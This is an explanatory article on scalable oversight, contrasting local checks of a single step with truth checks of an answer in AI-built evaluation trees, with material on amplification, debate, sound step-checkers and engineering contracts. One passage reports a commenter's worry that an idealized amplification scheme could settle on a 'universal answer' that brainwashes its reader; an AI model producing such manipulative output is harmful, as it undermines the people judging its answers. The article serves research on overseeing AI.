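# Checking one step of a decomposition or verifying the whole subtree

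## What are the two checks an auditor can make?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems on work too large or too technical for one person to judge. In many of its proposals, people or AI models split a hard question into subquestions, split those again, and record an answer to each one. The result is an *evaluation tree*. An auditor who has no time to read the whole tree picks one answer in it to examine.

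An auditor can check an answer in two ways. In a *local check*, the auditor asks whether the answer follows from the answers directly beneath it, taking those as given. In a *truth check*, the auditor asks whether the answer is true. An answer can pass either check and fail the other, but the two are easy to confuse because both end in a verdict on the same answer.

### Why AI work ends up in trees

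*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks as "beyond human scale" when a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough information to judge how an AI agent performed them. Its examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. People can observe how the economy does under a policy, but only years later. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) adds cases such as machine code, which is too technical for most users to assess, and a new gene in an ecosystem, whose effects may take a long time to appear. People split up such work in the hope that someone who cannot judge the whole can still judge a part.

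Christiano and colleagues propose training a model on such tasks by *amplification*. A person receives a question and poses subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round. In the paper's worked example, someone comparing two designs for a transit system asks about usefulness, cost and risks, and then splits cost into construction, maintenance and so on. The experiments used only five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in the person's place. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments provide no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks.

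*Recursive reward modeling* applies a similar idea to feedback. A reward model learns what a user wants from the user's judgments, and its scores are used to train an agent. When the user cannot judge the agent's results alone, Leike and colleagues propose that agents trained on narrower tasks help. If the agent writes research papers, for example, a helper would review whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reports them accurately. Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

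*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a talk by the research non-profit Ought, describes *factored evaluation*, in which a judge assesses an answer by using easier subquestions. Suppose two experts disagree about whether you should have laser eye surgery, and you cannot tell who is right, or even which of two lists of relevant factors is better. You can still read ten Reddit posts about the surgery and see which expert reports them correctly. Enough small checks like this let you judge the lists and eventually the advice. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) contrasts this with factored generation, in which participants use the subquestions to produce the answer. Evaluation looked more promising, partly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku.

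### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can ship a software update, and an AI system gives it this tree.

- This software update is safe to release.
  - The tests pass.
  - No data can be lost.
    - The migration copies every table.
    - Old tables are kept for 30 days.
  - Speed is unchanged.

(A migration moves data from an old database layout to a new one.) Each entry in the list is a *node*, which consists of a question and its recorded answer, though the list shows only the answers. The top node is the *root*. The nodes directly beneath a node are its *children*, and a node with no children is a *leaf*. A *subtree* is a node and everything below it. A *step* is the move from the answers of a node's children to the answer of the node itself. This tree has two steps and four leaves.

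Real systems build similar trees. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on how far to trust the work of AI agents, has a language model expand a claim about a coding task into subclaims such as "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". The method aims for subclaims that are each necessary and jointly sufficient, so that the parent claim is true exactly when all of them are. A local check only requires the subclaims to be jointly sufficient, and an unnecessary one does no harm.

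Now take the node "no data can be lost". The question in a local check is:

> Suppose that the migration copies every table and that old tables are kept for 30 days. Does it follow that no data can be lost?

The question in a truth check is:

> Is it true that no data can be lost?

The children appear only in the local question, where the auditor assumes they are true without vouching for them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI debate, uses the same idea in its "one-step aggregator", a procedure that should return the correct answer to a problem when given correct answers to its subproblems. There is no guarantee when those inputs are wrong. In one experiment, Ought asked the judges a graded version of the local question, telling them to assume the subclaims and say "how likely is the root claim to be true?"

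### Four combinations of step and answer

A step is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all the children's answers are true. Whether the step to "no data can be lost" is valid depends on how we read the sentences, so we will consider two readings. In both, "data" means the records that the old tables hold on the day of the update.

On the strict reading, "copies every table" means that every record in every table arrives intact in the new database. The step is then valid, because the first child is sufficient on its own and the 30 days are an extra safeguard. On the loose reading, the phrase means only that each old table has a counterpart in the new database. The step is then invalid, because both children could be true while records go missing in the transfer, and if nobody notices within 30 days, the originals disappear too.

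Either kind of step can sit beneath a true answer or a false one:

| Step | Answer | What the migration does | Local check | Truth check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (strict reading) | True | Copies every record intact | Pass | Pass |
| Valid (strict reading) | False | Skips the table of archived invoices | Pass | Fail |
| Invalid (loose reading) | True | Creates every table and, as it happens, copies every record | Fail | Pass |
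| Invalid (loose reading) | False | Creates every table but cuts long notes off at 255 characters | Fail | Fail |

The skipped invoices are an example of *accumulation error*, in which a sound step reaches a false answer because it relies on a false answer lower down. An auditor who passes this step has made no mistake, because the local check covers only whether the data would be safe if the migration had copied every table, and it would. The error is one level down, at a leaf the auditor had no reason to open.

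In the lucky migration, the results are reversed. The truth check passes because the company loses nothing, but the local check fails because the two children on record do not establish the answer. If the same AI system uses the same two-line argument for next month's update, the next script may well truncate the notes. An auditor deciding whether to rely on the system's *reasoning* has therefore learned something from the failed local check that they could not have learned from the passed truth check.

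So neither verdict implies the other, but the two are connected through the children. If the answer is false, the step is invalid, at least one child is false, or both. If the step is valid and the children are all true, the answer is true. *Eureka* (2026), a paper on AI agents for scientific discovery, extends this last rule by induction from the leaves of a finite structure to its root.

### Two ways to check whether an answer is true

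An auditor can make a truth check without looking at the tree. For the software update, the auditor could run the migration on a full copy of the company's database and compare the records before and after. The comparison is *independent evidence* about the answer because it does not depend on the AI system's argument. It would expose both the missing invoices and the truncated notes.

The alternative is *subtree verification*, in which the auditor checks the step at the node and every step and leaf below it. Here the auditor makes one local check and then checks two leaves, opening the migration script to see what it copies and looking up how long the system keeps old tables. If everything holds, the answer is true and the auditor has also confirmed the argument for it. If something fails, the auditor knows which step or leaf is wrong.

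However, a failure in subtree verification does not show that the answer is false. In the lucky case above, the auditor finds an invalid step and has to stop there, without knowing whether "no data can be lost" is true. That row is marked as a pass in the table because a test on the real database would find no data loss. Subtree verification can establish an answer, but refuting one usually takes evidence from outside the argument.

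Automated fact-checking combines the two routes. *ToE* (2026) describes a system that first uses evidence about the claim itself to score the claim's veracity and the reliability of that verdict. A language model splits the claim into two to four subclaims, such as who was involved or whether the figures are right, only if the reliability score is too low. The system then merges the claim's own scores with those of its subclaims and passes the result up the tree.

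An older project shows how different the results of the two checks can be on the same tree. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. A program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized batches of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this up the tree until one summary remained. During training, human labelers checked each summary locally, giving it a grade rather than a pass or fail. They judged it only against the text the model had received for it, which higher in the tree meant other summaries.

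For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues took 40 popular books published in 2020, had two people read each one, and asked these readers to rate summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. Having read the book, they had independent evidence of whether a summary was true and did not need the tree. Their ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the individual tasks in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors from every level ending up in the final summary, while a labeler looking at one node sees only the errors made there. I would not read much into the exact size of the gap, since rating a summary of a novel is quite different from rating a summary of two pages, but its direction is what accumulated errors would produce.

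The team considered letting labelers go back to the original text whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. This would have added some truth checking to each local check, and the paper suggests it might have helped with the accumulation of errors. It was impractical because the models of the time could not take in enough text.

### What the auditor has to know, and how much there is to check

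To make a local check at "no data can be lost", the auditor has to understand the three sentences involved and know enough about databases to imagine how the children could be true and the answer false. The auditor does not need access to the migration script or even the ability to read it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires that a person be able to verify easily that a single step has the property it needs.

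Independent evidence requires access to the facts and a way to tell what they show. The software company can get both in an afternoon. For the transit system, Christiano and colleagues point out that a new data point on long-term results takes ten years. Even when evidence is available, it may be expensive. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read entire books to produce or judge summaries would have cost over 50 times as much per data point as their method.

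Subtree verification is the more demanding check because the auditor must be able to make a local check at every step below the node and directly confirm every leaf. In all but small trees, the leaves require different kinds of expertise. The transit example includes interest rates on public debt, delays on individual routes and the social consequences of the whole scheme, and few people could confirm all of them.

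The amount of checking in subtree verification also grows quickly with depth. Suppose every question above the leaves splits into three and the leaves lie five levels below the root. The tree then has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps and 3⁵ = 243 leaves. A local check at the root covers one item, while subtree verification there covers all 364. In general, a tree with branching *b* and depth *d* has *b^d* leaves and (*b^d* − 1)/(*b* − 1) steps, so doubling the depth to ten would bring the total to 88,573.

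The burden is very uneven across the tree:

| Levels below the root | Nodes at this level | Items to examine in one subtree verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | 364 |
| 1 | 3 | 121 |
| 2 | 9 | 40 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 81 | 4 |
| 5 (leaves) | 243 | 1 |

An auditor who picks nodes at random will land on a leaf two times out of three, and will examine about five and a half items on average to verify the subtree. The small claims at the bottom require examining only a few items, but the answers that someone will act on are at the top, where verifying the subtree means examining hundreds.

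Counting items ignores that some take more effort than others. Ought reports one factored-evaluation tree with only 42 subquestions that took 22 participants 195 assignments and over two months, and still produced no answer at the root. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for effort by comparing a series of local checks with one check of the whole claim on the same total budget. Splitting the budget leaves less effort for each local check, which never helps in itself, and a true claim has to pass every one of them. Decomposition is better only when each local check needs so much less effort than the whole-claim check that the reviewer can do it properly with its share of the budget.

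## When do correct steps guarantee a correct top-level answer?

Someone who cares about the root needs to know when many local checks add up to a true answer there. They do so under four conditions:

1. The tree is finite and has no loops, so no answer supports itself, directly or through other answers.
2. Every leaf is true.
3. Every step is valid.
4. Each answer means the same to its parent as it does to its own subtree.

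If all four conditions hold, the root is true. The proof is by induction on the *height* of a node, the length of the longest path from it down to a leaf. A node of height 0 is a leaf, so it is true by condition 2. Now take a node of height *h* and suppose that every node of smaller height is true. Its children have smaller heights, so each is true in the sense that its own subtree supports. The parent relies on them in that same sense, by condition 4, and its answer cannot be false when they are true, by condition 3, so the parent is true as well. Condition 1 ensures that the root has a finite height, so the induction reaches it.

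The third condition is strict: a step that only makes its conclusion probable does not meet it.

### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the root claim, "the archive is complete", rests on two children, "the archive is an exact copy of the live database" and "the live database is complete". The step from these children to the root is valid.

If the live database lacks the March invoices, the second child and the root are both false, which is a case of accumulation error.

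Changing the first child to "the archive has as many records as the live database" would make the step incorrect. If the live database is complete but the copying program wrote one record twice and skipped another, both children are true and the archive is still missing a record.

The fourth condition fails when a word changes its meaning between levels. For example, the team that examined the live database may have taken "complete" to cover only current customers, while the root also covers former ones. Every check then passes under its checker's reading, even though the archive may lack the former customers.

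For a loop, suppose that the support for "the live database is complete" is that the live database is an exact copy of the archive, and the archive is complete. If both databases are empty, each is indeed an exact copy of the other. Every leaf is true and every step is valid, but nothing in the argument shows that either database contains a single record. (Engineers do let two components rely on each other, under extra conditions that break the circle.)

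The guarantee fails in the same way for an infinite tree. For example, each archive in an infinite row could be an exact copy of the next and be judged complete because the next one is. If all the archives are empty, every leaf is true and every step is valid, but the root is false. Nobody can record an infinite tree, but some idealized procedures allow a person to delegate forever, and the guarantee does not cover them.

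### False roots and true roots

Equivalently, if the tree is finite and free of loops and meanings stay fixed, a false root implies at least one false leaf or invalid step. An auditor can find one by starting at the root and checking its step. If the step is invalid, the search ends. If it is valid, some child must be false, so the auditor moves to that child and repeats. Because the tree is finite, the search ends at an invalid step or a false leaf. The auditor must be able to recognize a false child at each level. Otherwise, the auditor knows only that there is a fault somewhere, which could be in any of the 364 items in the earlier example.

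A correct top-level answer does not guarantee that the steps or the leaves are correct. If a budget's two items cost 60 and 40 but the tree records 50 for each, the total of 100 is correct even though both leaves are wrong. Published proofs of true theorems can also contain a bad step. In *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2011) recalls rediscovering an error in a well-known topology textbook's proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, which states that if each of two sets can be paired one-to-one with part of the other, the two sets can be paired one-to-one with each other. Because the theorem is true, its conclusion gave readers no reason to suspect the proof.

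The distinction between false leaves and invalid steps can be removed by turning each step into a statement. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) introduces a series of posts on solving problems by splitting them up. In the series' formal model, an explanation of a statement *s* consists of statements *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ plus the statement "*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ imply *s*". Someone can dispute this last statement and explain it further like any other, and the inference that remains is trivially valid. An invalid step in the original tree becomes a false statement, and every false root has an unbroken chain of false statements leading down to a false leaf. The model also builds in condition 4, because its statements are claims rather than strings of words, so a sentence with two readings counts as two statements.

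The model's main theorem uses the same induction with "a person can verify it" in place of "it is true". Each statement has a difficulty, and *D*₀ is the set of statements with difficulty at most 1, which a person can verify directly. *D*₁ adds every statement that has an explanation made up only of statements in *D*₀, *D*₂ adds those with an explanation made up only of statements in *D*₁, and so on. In an idealized debate, one AI system defends a true answer by explaining it, and an opponent repeatedly picks the statement to explain next. The defender can always end at a statement the person can verify if and only if the answer belongs to one of these sets. This assumes the defender can find the best explanation that exists. The theorem characterizes which answers have a suitable tree, but an auditor still has to find out whether a particular tree is suitable.

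### What a sample of passed checks shows

The auditor's approval of the step that concludes "the archive is complete" is no evidence for either child claim, because a local check assumes both are true. The auditor would be equally justified in approving the same step for a company whose live database was empty.

The guarantee also requires every step to be valid and every leaf to be correct. Suppose the auditor of the tree with 121 steps and 243 leaves has confirmed everything except one step. If that step is invalid, its conclusion may be false, and so may every answer between it and the root, including the root's.

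Checking randomly chosen steps lets the auditor estimate how common invalid steps are, but two trees with the same rate can have opposite results at the root. Suppose each tree has one invalid step out of 121. In the first, the invalid step supports a claim that happens to be true, and the root is true. In the second, the invalid step is at the root, and its conclusion is false. A random sample of local checks cannot distinguish these trees unless it includes the invalid steps, and even then the auditor would need to check the truth of the roots to learn which is false.

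Sampled across many trees from one AI system, the rate measures how carefully that system reasons, which helps someone choosing between two systems. But a person about to delete the live database needs to know about one particular archive, and the rate can't settle that. Local checks also don't cover the leaves, where there is no step to judge, so even if every step is correct, separate evidence is needed that the leaves are true.

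### Proofs written for local checking

Mathematicians have an advantage over most auditors because a proof is supposed to consist of valid steps, but ordinary proofs make those steps hard to isolate. In *How to Write a Proof*, Lamport explains that he used to write proofs about computer systems as sequences of lemmas, mixing prose and formulas, but got lost in the details and could not keep track of what he had already proved. He proposed a hierarchical format instead, which "makes it much harder to prove things that are not true" (Lamport, 1993).

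In this format, a proof is a short list of numbered steps, ideally about four to ten. Each step has its own proof, which is either another numbered list or a sentence naming the facts the step uses. A reader can check any step locally by asking whether it follows from those facts.

Lamport demonstrates this on a four-sentence proof from a calculus textbook that a function whose slope is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. One step uses the Mean Value Theorem, which says that between any two points on a smooth curve, there is a place where the slope equals that of the straight line joining them. Lamport imagines a curious child who asks "Why?" after every assertion. Here the child would ask why the function is continuous, as the Mean Value Theorem requires. The answer is another theorem, 36 pages earlier in the book, that the proof doesn't mention. Lamport expands the step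 into three smaller ones that include the missing fact.

Several rules of the format correspond to the four conditions. The proof of step 3.3.4 may cite only steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3. All of these come earlier, so no step can support itself. The proof may not cite step 2.4.1, although it also comes earlier, partly because the writer may have proved it under a temporary assumption, such as "*n* is negative", that no longer holds. Citing it would then treat a conditional result as unconditional, which changes its meaning between levels.

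Every list must also end with a step marked "Q.E.D.", which asserts exactly what the list was meant to prove. The textbook proof had no such step. It showed that the function is larger at *b* than at *a*, but didn't explain why this proves the theorem. A reader could have approved all four sentences and still not had a proof of the theorem.

The writer, not the format, decides where to stop decomposing a proof. Someone writing for others can stop when the intended readers will find a step obvious. Lamport advises writers checking their own work to go further down whenever they have the slightest doubt. His *Computer-Hindered Verification (Humans Can Do It Too)* places hand-checked hierarchical proofs between ordinary proofs, which are easy to write but error-prone, and mechanical checking, which nearly eliminates false theorems but makes true ones very hard to prove. *Hierarchical proofs*,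 part of the documentation for TLA+, a formal language that Lamport uses, describes the mechanical version, in which a program checks whether an assertion follows from the facts cited for it. When Lamport had the calculus proof checked this way, he supplied five simple facts about real numbers without proof, such as *x* − *x* = 0. The program confirmed the steps that used these facts, but Lamport remained responsible for whether the facts were true.

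The evidence that structured proofs catch errors is mostly Lamport's own experience over two decades, and he says they make eliminating errors "possible, not inevitable". One mathematician wrote a structured proof but failed to find the Schröder–Bernstein error, so he wrote to Lamport. Lamport asked to see the proof, and the mathematician found the error while typing it up.

### When agreement at every node fixes the answers

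Amplification has the same structure, with a model in place of the recorded tree. Write *X*(*Q*) for the model's answer to a question *Q*, and *H* for the person who combines the model's answers to the subquestions *Q*₁, …, *Q*ₖ. Training pushes the model towards agreement with that person:

*X*(*Q*) = *H*(*Q*; *X*(*Q*₁), …, *X*(*Q*ₖ))

A model that satisfies this equation for every question is a *fixed point*, because another round of training would leave it unchanged. The equation is a local condition, since it relates each answer only to the answers directly below it and not to any external standard of truth.

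On a finite tree without loops, the equation has only one solution if the person always gives the same answer to a question when given the same subanswers. The person answers the questions at the bottom without help, so the model's answers there must match the person's. These answers determine the person's answers one level up, and so on to the root. Christiano and colleagues compare their approach to dynamic programming, in which a program solves the smallest problems first and builds larger solutions from them.

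A unique fixed point can still be wrong, because it contains any mistake the person makes in answering bottom questions or combining subanswers. For it to be correct, conditions 2 and 3 must also hold, and the toy experiments were set up to meet them. In one task, the question was where a given item ends up after *k* repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. To answer for 12 shuffles, the program standing in for the person asks about 6 shuffles twice in a row, and each question about 6 is split into two about 3. This continues down to single shuffles, for which the program always received the correct answer.

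Even there, the trained model only came close to agreement. Christiano and colleagues report that it was always less accurate than the combination of program and model it was imitating. Because the combination needed several correct subanswers at once, it was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was on questions one level shallower.

Other questions refer back to themselves. In the shortest-path task, the model had to find shortest paths in a network of 64 points. To answer "what is the first point on the path from *x* to *y*?", the program first asks the model the same question. It then gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbor of *x*. If both candidates are neighbors of *x*, it returns the one closer to *y*. The program finds the distance to *y* by asking for the first point on the path and adding 1 to the distance from there.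 Suppose neither *x* nor *z* is directly linked to *y*, and the model names *z* as the first point from *x*, and *x* as the first point from *z*. Then each point's distance to *y* must be one more than the other's, which is impossible.

A loop can also have too many solutions. If the person says yes to question A exactly when the model says yes to question B, and yes to B exactly when the model says yes to A, then "yes" to both is a fixed point and so is "no" to both. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes an ideal version of amplification in which a person consults a machine that answers just as that person would with access to the same machine. The commenter cousin_it objected that this definition probably has many fixed points, some of them strange, and that one might be a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer.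 Christiano agreed that if the chains of questions need not end, the person's behavior does not determine the machine's answers, and that ruling out a bad solution would take extra work.

One remedy is to give each question a budget that falls by one with every delegation. At zero, the person must answer alone, so the tree is finite again and the fixed point is unique. But some people at the bottom will have to answer questions that are still too hard for them, which produces false leaves.

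In practice, a model can learn to answer well even when the questions form a loop. This happened in the shortest-path task, probably because the program could also look up real links in the network, which gave correct answers an advantage over answers that were only consistent with each other.

### Checkers that must never accept a bad step

The discussion so far assumes that the auditor judges every step correctly. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how many mistakes a program makes while it learns to judge steps, particularly if it must never accept a bad one.

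The checker takes a problem and a chain of reasoning steps, and evaluates each step on the assumption that all earlier steps are correct. It accepts the chain only if every step passes. If an earlier step is faulty, the definition allows any verdict on the later ones, so a pass on a later step is uninformative unless all the steps before it are correct.

The learner starts with a finite class of candidate checkers, one of which is perfect. In each round it sees a chain and either names a step as the first faulty one or accepts the whole chain. Then an expert reveals the correct verdict. The learner makes a *soundness mistake* when it accepts a bad step, either by naming a later step or by accepting the whole chain. It makes a *completeness mistake* when it rejects a good step by naming a fault too early.

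If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes, but any of these may be accepting a bad step.

A learner that must never accept a bad step has to reject a step whenever any surviving candidate does. Its only mistakes are rejections of good steps, and each mistake eliminates at least one candidate but may eliminate no more. The bound on mistakes is now 1,023, the size of the class minus one, and Balcan and colleagues prove that for some classes no such learner can guarantee fewer. In their example, each candidate rejects exactly one chain, and no two reject the same one. When a surviving candidate rejects a chain, the learner must reject it too, and if the chain turns out to be correct, the learner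 eliminates only that candidate.

Allowing one soundness mistake reduces the maximum total in this example from 1,023 mistakes to one. The learner accepts everything until it is wrong once, and that mistake identifies the bad chain. For an arbitrary class of 1,024 candidates, the paper's general bound is 44 mistakes, one of which may be accepting a bad step.

How many good steps a learner must wrongly reject to avoid ever accepting a bad one depends heavily on what it has to distinguish. Suppose a puzzle has ten possible moves and the learner does not know which are legal. There are again 1,024 candidates, one for each set of legal moves. The learner can keep a list of moves known to be legal and reject all others. Each mistake adds a move to the list, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, all rejections of good steps. At the other extreme, Balcan and colleagues describe an infinite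 class in which a hidden direction in *d*-dimensional space determines which steps are correct. With *d* = 10, a learner that may accept up to eight bad steps can still be forced into an unlimited number of mistakes, while one that may accept nine needs to make only nine mistakes in total.

These worst-case results rest on two generous assumptions: the class contains a perfect checker, and an expert corrects every mistake. Where the results apply, the guarantee extends to generating answers. A model that produces a correct next step half the time completes a 20-step chain correctly about once in a million attempts. Balcan and colleagues have the model propose each step repeatedly until the checker accepts one, and answer "I don't know" if none is accepted after a fixed number of tries. If the checker never accepts a bad step, the system never outputs an incorrect chain, and an overly cautious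 checker only causes more refusals.

A chain of correct steps can still fail to answer the question. Balcan and colleagues note that their definition of correctness does not require progress towards a solution, so where progress matters, the expert who supplies the corrections has to judge that as well. Lamport's format includes a Q.E.D. step, which adds a check that the proof reaches the stated goal.

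## How do engineers combine checks on parts into a guarantee for the whole?

In the 1980s, computer scientists faced a similar problem when they tried to prove that programs running side by side would behave correctly. A direct proof has to cover every combination of states the programs can be in, and three programs with 1,000 states each have up to a billion combinations. Proving each program correct separately avoids this, but few programs work correctly in every setting. A division routine, for example, works only if its caller never passes it zero as the divisor.

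*Assume-guarantee reasoning* makes such conditions explicit. An engineer proves that a component meets its *guarantee* whenever its *assumption* holds, then separately proves that the assumption holds in the particular system. The first proof resembles a local check because it takes the assumption as given, but a local check doesn't include the second proof.

Programmers already described a program that runs alone by a precondition on its input and a postcondition on its output. Misra and Chandy (1981), in *Proofs of Networks of Processes*, extended this to processes that exchange messages, specifying each process by a pair of assertions. In 1983, Cliff Jones did something similar for programs that share memory. His *rely* condition limits what other programs may do to the shared variables while an operation runs, and his *guarantee* condition limits what the operation itself may do to them.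 Soon afterwards, Amir Pnueli wrote such claims as triples:

⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*P*⟩

This means that whenever component *M* is part of a system that satisfies *A*, the system also satisfies *P*.

### When one component relies on another

The simplest rule for combining two components has two premises:

1. ⟨*A*⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*A*⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ‖ *M*₂ ⟨*P*⟩

The symbol ‖ means the two components run together, and "true" is an assumption that every environment meets. So if *M*₁ ensures *P* given *A*, and *M*₂ ensures *A* in any environment, the pair ensures *P*.

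*Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu, 2003) applies the rule to a small communication channel with two components, Input and Output. Input accepts an item, sends it to Output, waits for an acknowledgement and starts again. Output outputs the item and then sends the acknowledgement. The desired property is that inputs and outputs alternate, starting with an input.

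Input cannot ensure this alone, because it would accept a second item too early if its partner acknowledged the first without outputting it. Let *A* be the assumption that the partner produces exactly one output between each send and its acknowledgement, and none at any other time. The first premise then holds, because Input accepts nothing new until the acknowledgement arrives, and by then the partner has produced exactly one output. The second premise holds because Output, checked on its own, satisfies *A* through its cycle of receiving, outputting and acknowledging. Inputs and outputs therefore alternate, and we can show this without listing the combined states of the two components.

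*A* must be strong enough to keep Input from violating the property, as the first premise requires, but weak enough that Output satisfies *A*, as the second requires.

### When two components rely on each other

In many systems, each component works correctly only if the others do. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) gives the example of two processes that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction. One process holds *a*, the other holds *b*, and whichever holds the larger number subtracts the smaller one from it. In a realistic implementation, the first process reads *b* and then subtracts it from *a* in a separate step. The result is correct only if the second process does not change *b* between those two steps, and the second process depends on the first in the same way.

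A circular rule would cover such cases:

1. ⟨*P*₂⟩ *M*₁ ⟨*P*₁⟩
2. ⟨*P*₁⟩ *M*₂ ⟨*P*₂⟩

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ *M*₁ ‖ *M*₂ ⟨*P*₁ and *P*₂⟩

This rule is unsound if its premises are ordinary if-then statements. "If *P*₂ then *P*₁" and "if *P*₁ then *P*₂" are both true when *P*₁ and *P*₂ are both false, as in the example of the two empty databases that were each used to confirm the other.

Abadi and Lamport show when the circle is harmless, using two variables, *c* and *d*, that both start at 0. One process keeps copying *d* into *c*, and the other keeps copying *c* into *d*. Consider two pairs of guarantees:

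| First process | Second process | Does the pair deliver both? |
|---|---|---|
| *c* is always 0, assuming *d* is always 0 | *d* is always 0, assuming *c* is always 0 | Yes |
| *c* is eventually 1, assuming *d* is eventually 1 | *d* is eventually 1, assuming *c* is eventually 1 | No, both stay at 0 forever |

In each row, both processes meet their own specification. (In the second row, a variable that reaches 1 has to stay there long enough for the other process to copy it.)

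The first row works because of induction over time. Abadi and Lamport read each specification to mean that if the assumption has held through moment *n*, the guarantee holds through moment *n* + 1. Both variables are 0 at the start. If both have been 0 through moment *n*, each process's assumption has held through moment *n*, so both variables are still 0 at moment *n* + 1. The extra moment is essential because, if each guarantee only had to last as long as its assumption, both variables could jump to 1 at the same instant without either process breaking its specification.

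"Always 0" is a *safety property*, which requires that nothing bad ever happens, so any violation occurs at a particular moment. The first process to break its guarantee would do so while its assumption still held, which its specification forbids. "Eventually 1" is a *liveness property*, which requires that something good eventually happens. Abadi and Lamport call its violations "sins of omission". At every moment, *c* could still become 1 later, so there is no first violation for the induction to rule out.

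Some circular arguments about liveness are still sound. McMillan's *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* gives the example of a processor in which an instruction may have to wait for the result of another. To prove that every instruction eventually receives its inputs, the engineer has to assume that other instructions eventually produce results, and to prove that they produce results, the engineer has to assume that they receive their inputs. But the instruction that produces a value always enters the processor before the instruction that uses it, so the engineer can prove the claim for instructions arriving at time *t* by assuming results only for those that arrived up to *t* − 1.

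McMillan's rule allows circular arguments if every circle contains at least one such delay. A program can check the resulting conditions, and for this processor the proof reduced to five subgoals that took 3.2 seconds in total. The two copying processes fail the rule's test at the first moment because there is no earlier moment to make assumptions about.

Circular rules may not be essential. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show that engineers can easily convert circular proofs into non-circular ones and back. They also show that several published rules are incomplete, meaning that some true properties cannot be proved with those rules alone.

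### Contracts

A *contract* is a pair *C* = (*A*, *G*) of an assumption and a guarantee. In *Contracts for System Design*, Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018) describe the use of contracts in industries where a manufacturer assembles parts from many suppliers. Each supplier works from its own contract, and the manufacturer has to know that the parts will work together. They cite 2008 market data in which system integration, testing and verification had the highest rate of delays of any design task in the car industry, at 63%.

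*Contract Theories*, an earlier set of slides by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), gives the formulas. *A* and *G* are sets of possible system runs. An environment is acceptable if all its runs are in *A*. A component meets the contract if every run it can produce in an acceptable environment is in *G*. To keep the formulas simple, *G* also includes every run outside *A*, since the contract doesn't constrain the component there.

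The first operation is *refinement*. A contract *C*′ refines *C* if it accepts at least as many environments and allows no additional outcomes:

*C*′ ≼ *C* if and only if *A*′ ⊇ *A* and *G*′ ⊆ *G*

Any component built to *C*′ can then replace one built to *C*. A designer can approve the replacement by comparing the two contracts, without inspecting the component's internals or rechecking the rest of the system.

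The second operation is *composition*, which computes the contract of two components together:

*G* = *G*₁ ∩ *G*₂

*A* = (*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂) ∪ ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂)

The combined guarantee is that both guarantees hold. The combined assumption can be weaker than requiring both assumptions to hold, because each component may satisfy part of the other's assumption. The term ¬(*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂) covers runs that cannot occur when both components meet their contracts, so the environment does not have to prevent them. The result is the weakest assumption under which each component's own assumption is met.

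Together, the operations let suppliers build their parts without seeing each other's work. Two contracts are *compatible* if at least one environment suits their composition. If *C*₁ and *C*₂ are compatible and each supplier builds to a refinement of its own contract, the refined contracts are also compatible, and their composition refines *C*₁ ⊗ *C*₂, the composition of the originals.

### The software update as a set of contracts

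The earlier tree for the software update had four leaves, each stated without conditions. As contracts, they might read:

| Leaf | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Records reach the new code intact | The new code handles them correctly |
| The migration copies every table | Nobody changes the old tables while the script runs, and 500 GB of disk space is free | Every record arrives intact |
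| Old tables are kept for 30 days | Nobody deletes them by hand | The old tables stay on the disk for 30 days |
| Speed is unchanged | The new database has the same indexes as the old one | Searches take no longer than before |

(An index is a lookup structure that makes searches faster.)

Combining the parts removes the assumption in the first row, because the migration guarantees that the records arrive intact. The other assumptions remain, so the root claim has to include them: "this software update is safe to release if nobody changes or deletes the old tables, there is enough disk space and the indexes match".

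None of the four contracts supplies the missing conditions. If the company's online shop takes orders during the migration, any order placed after the script has copied the orders table will be missing from the new database. The migration script is guaranteed to copy records intact but not to rebuild the indexes, so the new database may also be slower. In the original tree, an auditor could easily have accepted both leaves without noticing either problem.

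Engineers can also use the contracts to find two parts that interfere with each other. Suppose the disk holds 800 GB and the old tables take up 500 GB. The third contract keeps them there for 30 days, which leaves 300 GB, but the migration needs 500 GB. Each leaf is reasonable on its own, and the contracts are compatible because a larger disk would satisfy both, but this server's disk is too small.

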